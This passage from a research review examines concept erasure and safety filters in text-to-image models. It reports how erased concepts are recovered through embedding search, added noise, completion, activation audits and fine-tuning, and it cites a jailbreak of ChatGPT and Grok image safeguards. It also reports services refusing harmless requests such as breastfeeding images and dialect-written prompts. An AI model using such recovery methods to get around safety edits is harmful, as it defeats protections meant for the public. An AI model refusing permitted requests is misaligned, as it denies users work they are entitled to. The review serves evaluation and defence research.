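UCE seems to do the least harm, but it also left the erased object recognisable in over 40% of pictures. Removal can also lower the quality of pictures that show the right thing. After UCE erased "cat", pictures of related concepts scored 72.4 for freedom from visible flaws, down from 87.7, using a model trained on human ratings. Eleven people who compared pictures side by side also found the original model's pictures better in quality and less distorted than UCE's, but this is modest support because they all came from the researchers' own institution.

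A developer can try to protect related concepts by listing them as things to preserve. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other related animals to this list one by one, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. The small example of UCE with Van Gogh and Munch shows the same conflict. A provider might also do less damage by choosing a more suitable replacement for the removed concept than the empty prompt Amara and colleagues normally used where a method needed one. Their own attempts at this, such as replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism", didn't consistently help.

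#### Too narrow and too broad at once

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". They found that a single edit can remove both too little and too much. In their examples, models with "bird" erased still drew a red bird, and models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

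For concepts that should have survived, one vision-language judge recognised the correct concept in 92% of the original model's pictures, but in only 55% to 68% after erasure. The loss was greatest for concepts close to the target. UCE again did best, but its fall from 92% to 68% is far larger than its losses in EraseBench. The more complicated prompts may explain some of this difference, which is a good reason not to treat either result as UCE's general effect on other concepts.

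Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, in which a description meant for one object ends up on another. After erasing "couch", they asked for pairs such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". Some models left out the couch, which was acceptable, but drew the plant blue. In another case, a wooden bench was missing and the bird was made of wood. The original model gave the second object the wrong attribute in about 35% of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52% and 62%. A test that only checked for the plant would count many of these pictures as successes.

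Erasing broader terms caused the opposite problem. When the researchers erased "vehicle", requests for cars and bicycles still worked. They repeated this for 11 broad categories. With narrower words in the prompt, seven of the categories remained recognisable in more than 80% of pictures, whichever method was used. Vehicles, for instance, appeared in 95.7% of pictures before UCE and 94.2% after. A provider could present those cars as evidence that its service still handles other requests well, even though they are failures of removal by its own definition.

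Erasing narrower versions one after another, such as "red couch" and then "large couch", removed couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. But that comparison measured only how often couches appeared. Wu and colleagues' experiment with 100 celebrities suggests that a long series of edits can ruin other content, so erasing couches this way may also badly damage images of other things.

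### How often filters refuse permitted requests

A filter leaves the model's abilities intact, but if it blocks a harmless request, the user gets no picture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *OVERT* with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. They sent each of five services up to 1,800 such prompts and a similar number of harmful ones. They counted a harmful request as safely handled if the service refused it or returned a harmless picture.

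| Service | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests safely handled |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Safer services also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the services in the same order). But a service can refuse more without being safer. DALL·E 3 for developers refused about half as many harmless requests as FLUX1.1 Pro and handled more of the harmful ones safely. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless requests but only 67% of the harmful ones. It refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, then accepted a realistic version of the same scene.

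Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept prompts that another model tended to refuse, and they ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. On everyday captions, *SafeGuider* (2025) found that commercial moderation tools let through 96% to 99.85% of harmless prompts. GuardT2I, an open filter, let through only 27% of one set and 52% of another.

Cheng and colleagues also used their own definition of "harmless", which a provider may not share. If a service's policy forbids showing a fictional spy's driving licence, refusing to draw one is not over-refusal. Their method can generate prompts for a particular policy, and they tried it with a rule that allows only the work of dead authors. A provider with a rule against living artists' styles could use such prompts to check that its service still accepts requests for Van Gogh's style.

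Services can also reduce refusals by rewriting requests. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the harmless prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 3% of them instead of 74%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. If a provider reported only its refusal rate, rewriting would look like an improvement even though many users would have received a picture of something else.

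All five services now have successors, and the newer figures vary widely. In a study of stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (*IMPLICIT-Bench*, 2026) sent 5,493 requests to each of two current models. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of them, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. The prompts were mostly plain scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. The researchers weren't studying refusals, so some of the missing pictures may have causes other than a filter.

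*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of tools for interactive fiction, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. This is a single case and, like the complaints on Adobe's and OpenAI's forums, doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

### Who bears the refusals

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested five models with 161 prompts, mostly for realistic pictures of people. The models blocked or restricted about 24% of the attempts. Four of the five refused to show a baby breastfeeding, and none produced a usable picture of a person giving birth. The models also blocked some prompts about menstruation, anorexia, obesity and severe acne. Health educators need such pictures. All five models drew a mafia boss, but only Midjourney drew a pole dancer.

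All five models in the study refused any prompt containing the word "nude", including one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Some still produced new versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* when the prompt avoided the word, so the rule blocked artists who described their work plainly but let others get much the same picture. The study tried each prompt once per model, and three of the five models came from Stability AI, so it is better evidence of which subjects caused problems than of how often they did.

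Refusals can also depend on where a scene takes place. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that almost all the prompts DALL·E 3 refused were political, and that it refused political prompts about non-Western countries more often than those about Western ones. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused at most 20% of prompts in any category, with no major skew, and Imagen 3 refused none. The study counted a refusal only after at least five failed attempts, so users who try only once would see more refusals.

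Text filters can also block harmless prompts more often when they are written in certain dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) rewrote thousands of prompts in five English dialects and ran them through three text filters. NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Adding typos that changed the prompts' embeddings about as much as the dialects did had almost no effect, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialects. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed somewhat more harmful prompts in most dialects than in standard American English.

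A language model translated the prompts, and no native speakers checked them, so the gap for real users might be smaller or larger. The researchers also couldn't test the filters inside commercial image services. But the gap disappeared when they retrained a filter on equal amounts of each dialect. Providers can therefore fix at least some over-refusal without making their services less safe.

### When the loss is worth accepting

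How much loss to accept depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a filter puts the chance that a picture is forbidden at p. Letting a forbidden picture through does harm H, and blocking a harmless one causes loss L. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L / (H + L)

If letting through something forbidden does 999 times as much harm as blocking something allowed, the filter should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being forbidden. If the two harms are equal, it should block only what has more than a 50% chance of being forbidden.

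The case for a very low blocking threshold is clearest for sexual images of minors, because one failure can do lasting harm to a real child, while a mistaken block usually denies someone a picture they could make another way. That reasoning supports OpenAI's decision to treat faces as children's when their age is unclear. It doesn't justify refusing a picture of breastfeeding, which protects no one, or leaving a model unable to draw two objects together if another method removes the same content without that damage.

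For artistic styles, the case for accepting much damage is weak. Copyright doesn't generally protect a style, so many of the blocked pictures would have been lawful, and the damage affects other painters' styles, which nobody asked the provider to remove. A living illustrator who competes with imitations of her work may weigh this differently, and may not mind damage to similar styles. But a filter on her name would stop the most direct requests with little harm to anyone else. Erasing her style from the weights would prevent more of the imitations but, judging by EraseBench's results, would probably also make the model worse at the styles of artists who paint like her.

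## Can a removed concept still be recovered?

When an altered model draws a barn instead of the church it was asked for, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or only the connection between the word and the picture. Lu and colleagues call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Counting churches in the model's output doesn't show which has happened. A diffusion model returns a coherent picture for almost any input, even a string of random letters, so they argue that a coherent picture without the concept is weak evidence that the model no longer has it.

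### Avoidance and destruction

How often a model draws a church on request depends on how likely it is to draw one with no request at all, and on how much the request raises that likelihood. In terms of odds (the chance of a church divided by the chance of anything else), Bayes' rule gives

odds with the request = odds without a request × boost from the request

Avoidance weakens the boost. Destruction lowers the odds without a request, in the ideal case to zero. Some invented figures show why the difference matters:

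| Model | Churches without a request | Boost from the word "church" | Churches on request | Churches if another input gives the old boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1,900 | 95% | 95% |
| After avoidance | 1% | 1 | 1% | 95% |
| After destruction | 0.0001% | 1,900 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Both altered models would pass an ordinary test, because rates of 1% and 0.2% are equally hard to distinguish from detector errors. But if someone finds another input that works as well as the word once did, the model that only avoids churches will generate them as often as it did before it was altered.

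A method's formula doesn't always show which kind of change the method makes. ESD trains the network's prediction only for prompts with the concept's name, and Lu and colleagues classify it as avoidance. Its derivation, however, starts from making pictures of the concept less likely in general, which would suggest destruction.

### How the probes work

A probe tests for knowledge of the concept left in the model after erasure. Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods on ten objects and three styles, and ran several probes on the resulting models. The work involved over 100,000 pictures, according to their project page.

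Six of the methods are UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, STEREO and gradient ascent. The seventh, Task Vector, first trains a copy of the model to become better at the concept, then moves the original weights the opposite way:

W_new = W − a(W_trained − W)

Lu and colleagues set a to 1.75. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the method would lower it to 0.465.

| Probe | What the tester does | Access needed | What a positive result shows |
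|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Adjusts an artificial word embedding to fit example pictures of the concept | Weights and example pictures | Some input still leads to the concept, though the embedding may supply part of it |
| Prompt search | Has a program look for text that produces the concept | Weights, in this experiment | Text alone can still lead to the concept |
| Inpainting | Blanks out the centre of a picture of the concept and has the model fill it in | A way to edit pictures | The model can complete the concept from its surroundings |
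| Completion | Has the original model start a picture and the altered one finish it | Both models and the sampling process | The altered model can continue the concept once it has begun to form |
| Added noise | Mixes fresh noise into the picture at every step | The sampling process | The concept is still within reach of the ordinary prompt |
| Classifier guidance | Steers the unfinished picture with a classifier trained to recognise the concept | The sampling process and labelled examples | The model can draw the concept if something else steers it there |
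| Tracing | Erases the concept at increasing strengths and compares the results | The erasure process itself | Whether the method resembles avoidance or destruction |

### What the probes recovered

The next table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised the right subject in pictures of other things. These percentages cover only the ten objects, because Lu and colleagues judged the styles by CLIP scores.

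| Method | Ordinary prompt | Embedding search | Prompt search | Completion from step 10 | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
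| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to work, and UCE has the worst score, 4.4%. Embedding search raises UCE's score to 71.2%, almost as high as its score for concepts that were not erased. STEREO's score rises only from 0.0% to 6.3%.

A high score in embedding search could, however, mean that the embedding brought the concept in from outside rather than recovered it from the model, because the method was designed to teach a model new things, such as the look of one person's pet, from a few pictures. The same search, with the same kind of example pictures, mostly failed on gradient ascent and STEREO, which counts against this explanation.

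Those two models are also worse at drawing in general, which might make recovery harder. But this can't explain most of the gap, because dividing each method's recovery rate by its score on unrelated concepts still gives 95% for UCE (71.2 / 75.0) and 12% for STEREO (6.3 / 52.8). STEREO seems to block the concept far more thoroughly.

Prompt search recovered less than embedding search from most models, because real words can express only a small part of what arbitrary embeddings can. The difference is largest for RECE, where prompt search recovered 7.2% and embedding search 58.2%. RECE erases only small embeddings, and an embedding search with no size limit may find larger ones.

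#### Starting from part of a picture

STEREO's weak point is completing pictures that the original model started. When the original ran the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, the STEREO model turned 3.2% of the unfinished pictures into pictures of the erased concept. When the original ran the first 10, this rose to 21.2%. STEREO was trained to resist adversarial prompts, and an unfinished picture that already shows part of a church bypasses that defence.

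The unfinished picture already contains some of the concept, because the early steps largely settle the layout. But the gradient ascent model started from the same kind of unfinished picture, and only 3.2% of its finished pictures showed the concept. The STEREO model must therefore have supplied part of the concept itself, unless the gradient ascent model was too damaged to finish a good start. That is unlikely, because the two models scored about the same on unrelated concepts (52.2% for gradient ascent and 52.8% for STEREO).

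The inpainting results are harder to interpret because the blank square covered less than a fifth of each picture, so the classifier could often recognise a church from the rest. It recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the filled-in pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unaltered model, but these high rates don't necessarily mean that every method failed. CLIP scores for the square alone are more useful. They fell from 29.5 for the unaltered model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The Task Vector model, which had resisted embedding search well, still filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

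#### Adding noise

The added-noise probe supplies no example pictures and leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't easily add the concept itself. Ordinary sampling follows one path from the starting noise to the picture. The probe adds fresh noise at each step, which varies the path. If the altered model only steers around the concept, some of these paths may still produce it.

The rates in the table come from the best of 24 pictures per prompt, as chosen by CLIP, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for ordinary prompts. Lu and colleagues also tried standard samplers that add a moderate amount of noise. With one of these, the concept appeared in 18.3% of UCE's pictures, so the stronger noise added less than four points. For ESD-u, the stronger noise doubled the rate, from 13.8% to 27.7%.

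They also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a chance above zero of appearing. The argument assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is what the probe is meant to test, and a chance above zero could still be too small to matter. The measured rates are much better evidence. In one example, the noise brought back a church after both embedding search and prompt search had failed, so the probe that is strongest on average doesn't make the others unnecessary.

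#### Tracing the change

For the tracing probe, Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at each of several erasure strengths and measured how far the pictures' CLIP embeddings had moved from the original. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the pictures moved steadily away as erasure strength increased and often settled on one replacement, as one would expect if the request still guided the model towards the concept but the model could only produce something similar. With ESD, the pictures changed abruptly and then varied a lot, much like pictures generated without a request.

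Tracing can mislead because a model that only avoids a concept can also replace it consistently. For example, if a developer uses UCE to replace churches with barns, the model will generate barns when prompted for churches.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD, because every kind of probe recovered much of what they had been used to remove. Task Vector and STEREO don't clearly fit either description. The exact recovery rates are less certain. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps, a fifth of the number in the original experiments, and longer training might have made the concepts harder to recover. They also tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

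### An audit inside the network

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues looked for traces of erased concepts in the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as it generates an image. A single activation contributes to many concepts, so the raw numbers are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as fur.

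Their audit compares the original model with the altered one, then tries to restore what the erasure weakened:

1. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same street scene with a cat and with a dog. They keep the cases in which the original model draws the cat and the altered one doesn't.
2. They choose three places in the network where the original responds most to the change of word, and train a sparse autoencoder at each, using only the original's activations.
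3. They measure how much each feature rises when the prompt says "cat" instead of "dog", in both models.
4. They select the features that responded strongly and consistently in the original but weakly after erasure, ten at each place.
5. They add the original's missing response to the altered model's activations while it draws new scenes, with the same weights and prompts as before.

The audit selects features using the score V = A(1 − R). A is the feature's average rise in the original model divided by the standard deviation of that rise, and R is the share of the rise that remains after erasure. Suppose two features each rise by 2.0 on average in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A is 4 for both. In the altered model, the first rises by 0.4, so R is 0.2 and V is 3.2, while the second rises by 1.8, so R is 0.9 and V is 0.4. The audit would choose to restore the first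 feature because its score is higher.

As a control, Shi and colleagues added the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and the difference was statistically significant. They tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable pictures, and Shi and colleagues recovered the concept in 40 of those. The table shows how often the detector found the concept for some of the combinations.

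| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |

In the control, the rate was at most 6% for each of these combinations. Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles, characters and logos came back in only 14 of 39.

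Styles that the main audit failed to recover may still be in the model. Shi and colleagues also added the average difference between the original model's activations for the two prompts, without selecting features. This brought back the brushwork of Monet and Van Gogh, which the main audit had mostly missed. Seurat's high rates are also doubtful. He painted in small dots, and a check with "pointillism" as a competing label suggested that the detector may have been responding to dots in general.

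#### How far to trust the recovery rates

The count of 40 is generous because it includes every combination recovered under either of two rules for choosing places in the network. Individually, the rules recovered 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues had also seen results from the test scenes before settling some of their choices, and they call this part of the work exploratory.

A new test with everything fixed in advance gave a much weaker result. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the main experiment. The control produced no cats, so the effect is probably real, but it falls short of the paper's own threshold for recovery. On the newer FLUX.1-schnell, an attempt to recover a dog breed succeeded in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 in the control, a difference that could easily be chance.

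The detector also accepted some poor pictures, such as cat fur without a cat. In several bicycle experiments, repeated bicycle frames replaced the person described in the prompt. In a sample that three people judged, 10 of 20 pictures showed a recognisable cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 in the control.

The values added in the audit come from the original model, and they can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. So even a perfect picture of a cat would show only that the altered network can still turn the right internal signal into a cat, not that it still stores the signal. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the concept survives.

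### Which probes matter for a hosted service

The threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and change, determines whether any of this undermines a provider's claim. Users of a hosted service control only their requests and uploads. They can't enter an artificial embedding, add noise to the sampling process or change activations, so UCE's 71.2% doesn't measure a risk from them.

Prompt search and inpainting are closer to what users can do, but Lu and colleagues' rates for them aren't reliable estimates for a hosted service either. Their prompt search used the model's weights to find prompts, which users of a hosted service can't do, and there was no filter. But a large number of users can try many more wordings than a research team. The figure that matters is how often skilled people who try to get a forbidden picture from the whole service, with its filters on, succeed. OpenAI's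 tests with hired testers measure something close to this.

Outsiders can also run such tests. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the security company Mindgard had obtained graphic pictures from both ChatGPT and Grok. Such a result shows that the safeguards failed as a whole, but not whether the provider had changed the model, and it applies only to the version tested. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated tests from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

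The other probes are still useful to the provider, which has the weights. A filter mistake does less harm if the model can no longer draw nudity. If the model only avoids drawing it, an unusual request that gets past the filters may also get past the erasure. A provider that lets customers train their own versions of its model also has to consider which removed concepts that training could bring back.

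### Which probes matter for open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use embedding search, added noise and classifier guidance, so results like UCE's 71.2% are relevant to what the model's publisher can promise. Completion and the sparse-autoencoder audit also need the original model. If the publisher never released it, only the publisher can run these two probes as designed and report the results.

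Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) examined two light forms of this training, one that runs the erasure in reverse and one that teaches the model from a few example pictures. According to Shi and colleagues, such training can restore what the erasure had suppressed. This is the most important test for models with open weights, because people already routinely train them on small collections of pictures to add a character or a style.

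Training can teach a model something it never knew, so relearning a removed concept doesn't prove that the model still had it. A fair test compares the altered model with a similar one whose training data left the concept out. If the altered model relearns churches from 20 pictures and the comparison model needs 2,000, the erasure left most of the knowledge in place. If both need about the same number, the erasure worked about as well as leaving churches out of the training data, although a determined user could still teach the model to draw them.

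## Which methods hold up when strength and utility are measured together?

In Lu and colleagues' probes, the methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated pictures, so a provider needs to measure both on the same altered model. Moon and colleagues designed their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark to do this. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4: Safe Latent Diffusion, concept ablation, ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and Selective Amnesia. The last of these trains the network to draw a substitute while discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for other content. The researchers developed none of the seven themselves, so they had little reason to favour any.

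### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 33 targets in four categories (celebrities, artistic styles, characters and unsafe content), with 16,000 prompts for each target. For the Pokémon character Pikachu, a language model listed attributes such as clothing, action and surroundings, then wrote about 10,000 prompts that combine up to three of them, like Pikachu in a knight's armour. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 of these into five other European languages, which added 5,000 prompts. The last 1,000 are adversarial prompts, which a program found by searching for text whose CLIP embedding resembles the target's.

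They judged each altered model from six perspectives:

- faithfulness: how often the target still appears, and how good the pictures look
- alignment: whether pictures match their prompts, including the rest of a prompt that names the target
- pinpoint-ness: whether related concepts survive
- multilingual robustness: how often translated prompts produce the target
- attack robustness: how often adversarial prompts produce it
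- efficiency: how much time, memory and storage the method needs.

Pinpoint-ness was measured on the 100 dictionary entries whose CLIP embeddings were closest to the target's, by generating ten pictures of each entry and counting those that showed it correctly. For Van Gogh, the closest entries include Manet and Renoir but also, surprisingly, Darwin and Woolf.

The first four numeric columns below give the share of pictures that still showed the target. The last column gives the share of related concepts the model still drew, averaged over the four categories.

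| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 50.2% |
| Concept ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 13.1% |
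| Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% | 30.6% |

Every method removed celebrities fairly well, but none removed unsafe content nearly as well. Receler was the strongest overall, but the model it modified drew only about half as many related concepts as the original. UCE preserved the most related concepts and removed celebrities almost completely, but it barely reduced unsafe content.

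The other tests show differences that a single strength score wouldn't show. After concept ablation, celebrities still appeared in 2.2% of pictures when the prompts were in English, but in 12.8% when they were in other languages. Selective Amnesia took over 476 hours on one graphics processor, while none of the other methods took more than three.

### Pikachu and the banana

Removing Pikachu also made the models worse at drawing other yellow things. Moon and colleagues prompted the original model and each altered model ten times with "a photo of banana". The original drew a banana in eight of the ten pictures, UCE's model in six, ESD's and Selective Amnesia's in two each, and Receler's in one. In the published examples, MACE's model drew a banana in the wrong colour. Receler's model drew a yellow bird in only one of ten attempts, while the original drew one every time.

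With ten pictures each, UCE's drop from eight to six could easily be chance, but Receler's drop to one is very unlikely to be. The researchers picked the banana by hand as an example, though, and it makes Receler look worse than it was overall. Across all 100 words related to Pikachu, Receler's model drew 52.8% correctly, compared with 76.5% for the original and 75.0% for UCE.

UCE and Receler removed Pikachu itself equally well, each leaving it in less than 1% of pictures. Receler therefore did more damage in this case with almost no gain in removal.

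### Why UCE came first

Moon and colleagues also ranked the seven methods on nine measures and averaged the ranks. UCE had the best average, 2.8, followed by Receler at 3.3. A provider that looked only at this average might choose UCE to remove nudity, the task at which it did worst.

The ranking hides UCE's weakness in two ways. First, the ranks use averages over all four categories, so UCE's near-perfect result for celebrities partly offsets its failure on unsafe content. Second, five of the nine measures concern utility, three concern strength and one concerns efficiency. UCE ranked first or second on all five utility measures, but fifth or sixth on strength. Averaging the strength and utility ranks separately, giving the two averages equal weight and leaving out efficiency puts Receler first with 2.8 and UCE second with 3.4.

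Another common way to combine scores is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low:

H = 2ab / (a + b)

H is the harmonic mean of a, the share of pictures without the target, and b, the share of related concepts kept. In the benchmark's separate count for nudity, the original model produced nudity in 51.5% of pictures and kept 60.9% of related concepts, so a = 0.485, b = 0.609 and H = 0.54. Receler reduced nudity to 16.3% of pictures but kept only 32.7% of related concepts, which gives H = 0.47. Receler therefore scores lower than the original model, although it produces nudity in less than a third as many pictures.

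Measuring both scores against the original model corrects the worst of this problem. The original then removes 0% of its own nudity and scores zero, while Receler scores 0.60 and Safe Latent Diffusion 0.69. But a provider can't tell from the 0.69 that more than a fifth of Safe Latent Diffusion's pictures contain nudity.

The same problem occurs in Farashah and colleagues' test of removing celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With five or ten celebrities removed, GLoCE had a slightly higher harmonic mean than their own method, TEA. But GLoCE left 5.2% of the removed celebrities recognisable, compared with less than 1% for TEA. A provider facing a legal claim from one of those celebrities might care much more about that difference than about the harmonic mean.

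### Trade-off curves

Most erasure methods have a setting that controls how strongly they erase. A tester can draw a trade-off curve by trying several values and plotting the share of the target that remains against the share of other concepts kept. *EraseAnything++* (2026) presents a method for newer models that limits how much other content may degrade, and reports that raising this limit reduced detections of nudity but made unrelated pictures worse.

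Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, explain where such a trade-off can come from. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes everything in a word's contribution to the picture that points in the target's direction. Snoopy's direction also includes features that he shares with other cartoon characters, so removing all of it harms them too. Their method, CARE, uses an adjusted direction:

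d = (Σ + γI)⁻¹t

Here t is the target's direction, Σ describes how strongly the concepts to keep use each feature, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the setting. Suppose there are two features, one common to cartoon characters and one unique to Snoopy, and t is (1,1). The other characters use only the first feature, so Σ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal. With γ = 0.5, d is (0.67,2.00), so the edit acts mainly on Snoopy's unique feature. With γ = 100, the two parts of d are almost equal, as in AdaVD. A large γ therefore erases more but also damages the other characters more.

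One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When Upman and colleagues removed only Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE dominated AdaVD because it removed Snoopy more thoroughly and changed all five of the other subjects less. When they removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE again did less damage to the other subjects but left more of Mickey than AdaVD did. Neither method dominated in that test, so the choice depends on how important it is to remove Mickey thoroughly.

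Moon and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for styles and nudity.

| Method | Style still present | Related concepts kept | Nudity still present | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 60.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 21.3% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 54.1% |
| Concept ablation | 41.3% | 67.6% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 38.4% | 22.2% | 12.4% |
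| UCE | 36.3% | 69.6% | 51.4% | 57.1% |
| Selective Amnesia | 19.9% | 12.7% | 29.8% | 9.7% |
| Receler | 3.8% | 33.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| MACE | 19.6% | 46.9% | 39.9% | 13.3% |

For removing nudity, Safe Latent Diffusion dominates concept ablation, and Receler dominates ESD, Selective Amnesia and MACE. A provider can rule out the four dominated methods right away, but to choose among Safe Latent Diffusion, Receler and UCE, it must decide how much utility it would give up for strength.

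### Two providers, two answers

Setting a minimum standard for each measure and rejecting any method that misses one is safer than averaging the scores. Li and colleagues define the goal of erasure this way, seeking the strongest erasure among models that keep damage to other concepts and recovery of the erased concept by the most effective attack below separate limits.

An illustration website that wants to remove a painter's style might require that the style appear in at most 25% of pictures when users ask for it, and that the model keep at least two-thirds of the related concepts it could draw before. Two-thirds of the original 69.8% is 46.5%. Only Safe Latent Diffusion and MACE meet both requirements. Receler removes far more of the style but keeps too few related concepts, and UCE leaves too much of the style.

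The website could use either MACE or Safe Latent Diffusion if it runs the model itself. If it publishes the weights, it needs MACE, because users can switch off Safe Latent Diffusion. It should also repeat the test with the painter in question, since the benchmark's ten artists are all famous and dead.

Suppose the provider of a drawing tool for schools accepts nudity in at most 1% of pictures, even when a pupil deliberately asks for it. None of the seven methods comes close to meeting this limit. The benchmark's detector looks for inappropriate pictures in general, so the true figures for nudity may be lower, but Receler's 16.3% is far above 1%.

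The provider therefore needs a filter. If a filter caught 95% of nude pictures, nudity would still get through on 2.6% of these prompts with the original model (0.05 × 51.5%) and on 0.8% with Receler's. Receler's model with this filter would meet the standard, but so would the original model with a filter that caught 98.1%, and the original model would still be able to draw bananas for the pupils. This assumes that the filter works equally well on both models' pictures. It may catch fewer of Receler's if the nude pictures that remain after erasure are mainly unusual ones.

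### Results on newer models

Moon and colleagues' ranking doesn't carry over to newer models. In November 2026 Li and colleagues tested 11 existing methods on Stable Diffusion 3 and their own, CeFlune, which finds and retrains only the parts of the network that respond to a concept. They removed nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, one at a time. The table gives some of their results, which measure utility by the CLIP score for ordinary captions.

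| Method | Nudity still detected | Average for the six concepts | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 68.6% | 25.37 |
| UCE | 50.5% | 64.9% | 25.36 |
| HiRM | 49.5% | 64.8% | 25.33 |
| EraseAnything++ | 9.0% | 37.4% | 24.47 |
| SalUn | 19.5% | 7.3% | 25.82 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 27.0% | 6.6% | 24.75 |
| ESD | 15.0% | 4.2% | 21.36 |
| CeFlune | 9.0% | 3.2% | 24.83 |
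| ConceptPrune | 0.0% | 2.3% | 15.16 |

UCE had almost no effect on any of the six concepts. A plausible reason is that Stable Diffusion 3 lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE was designed to edit. Li and colleagues adapted UCE to this model themselves, so a better adaptation might remove more. ConceptPrune removed the most, but its CLIP score fell so far that its pictures probably had little to do with their captions.

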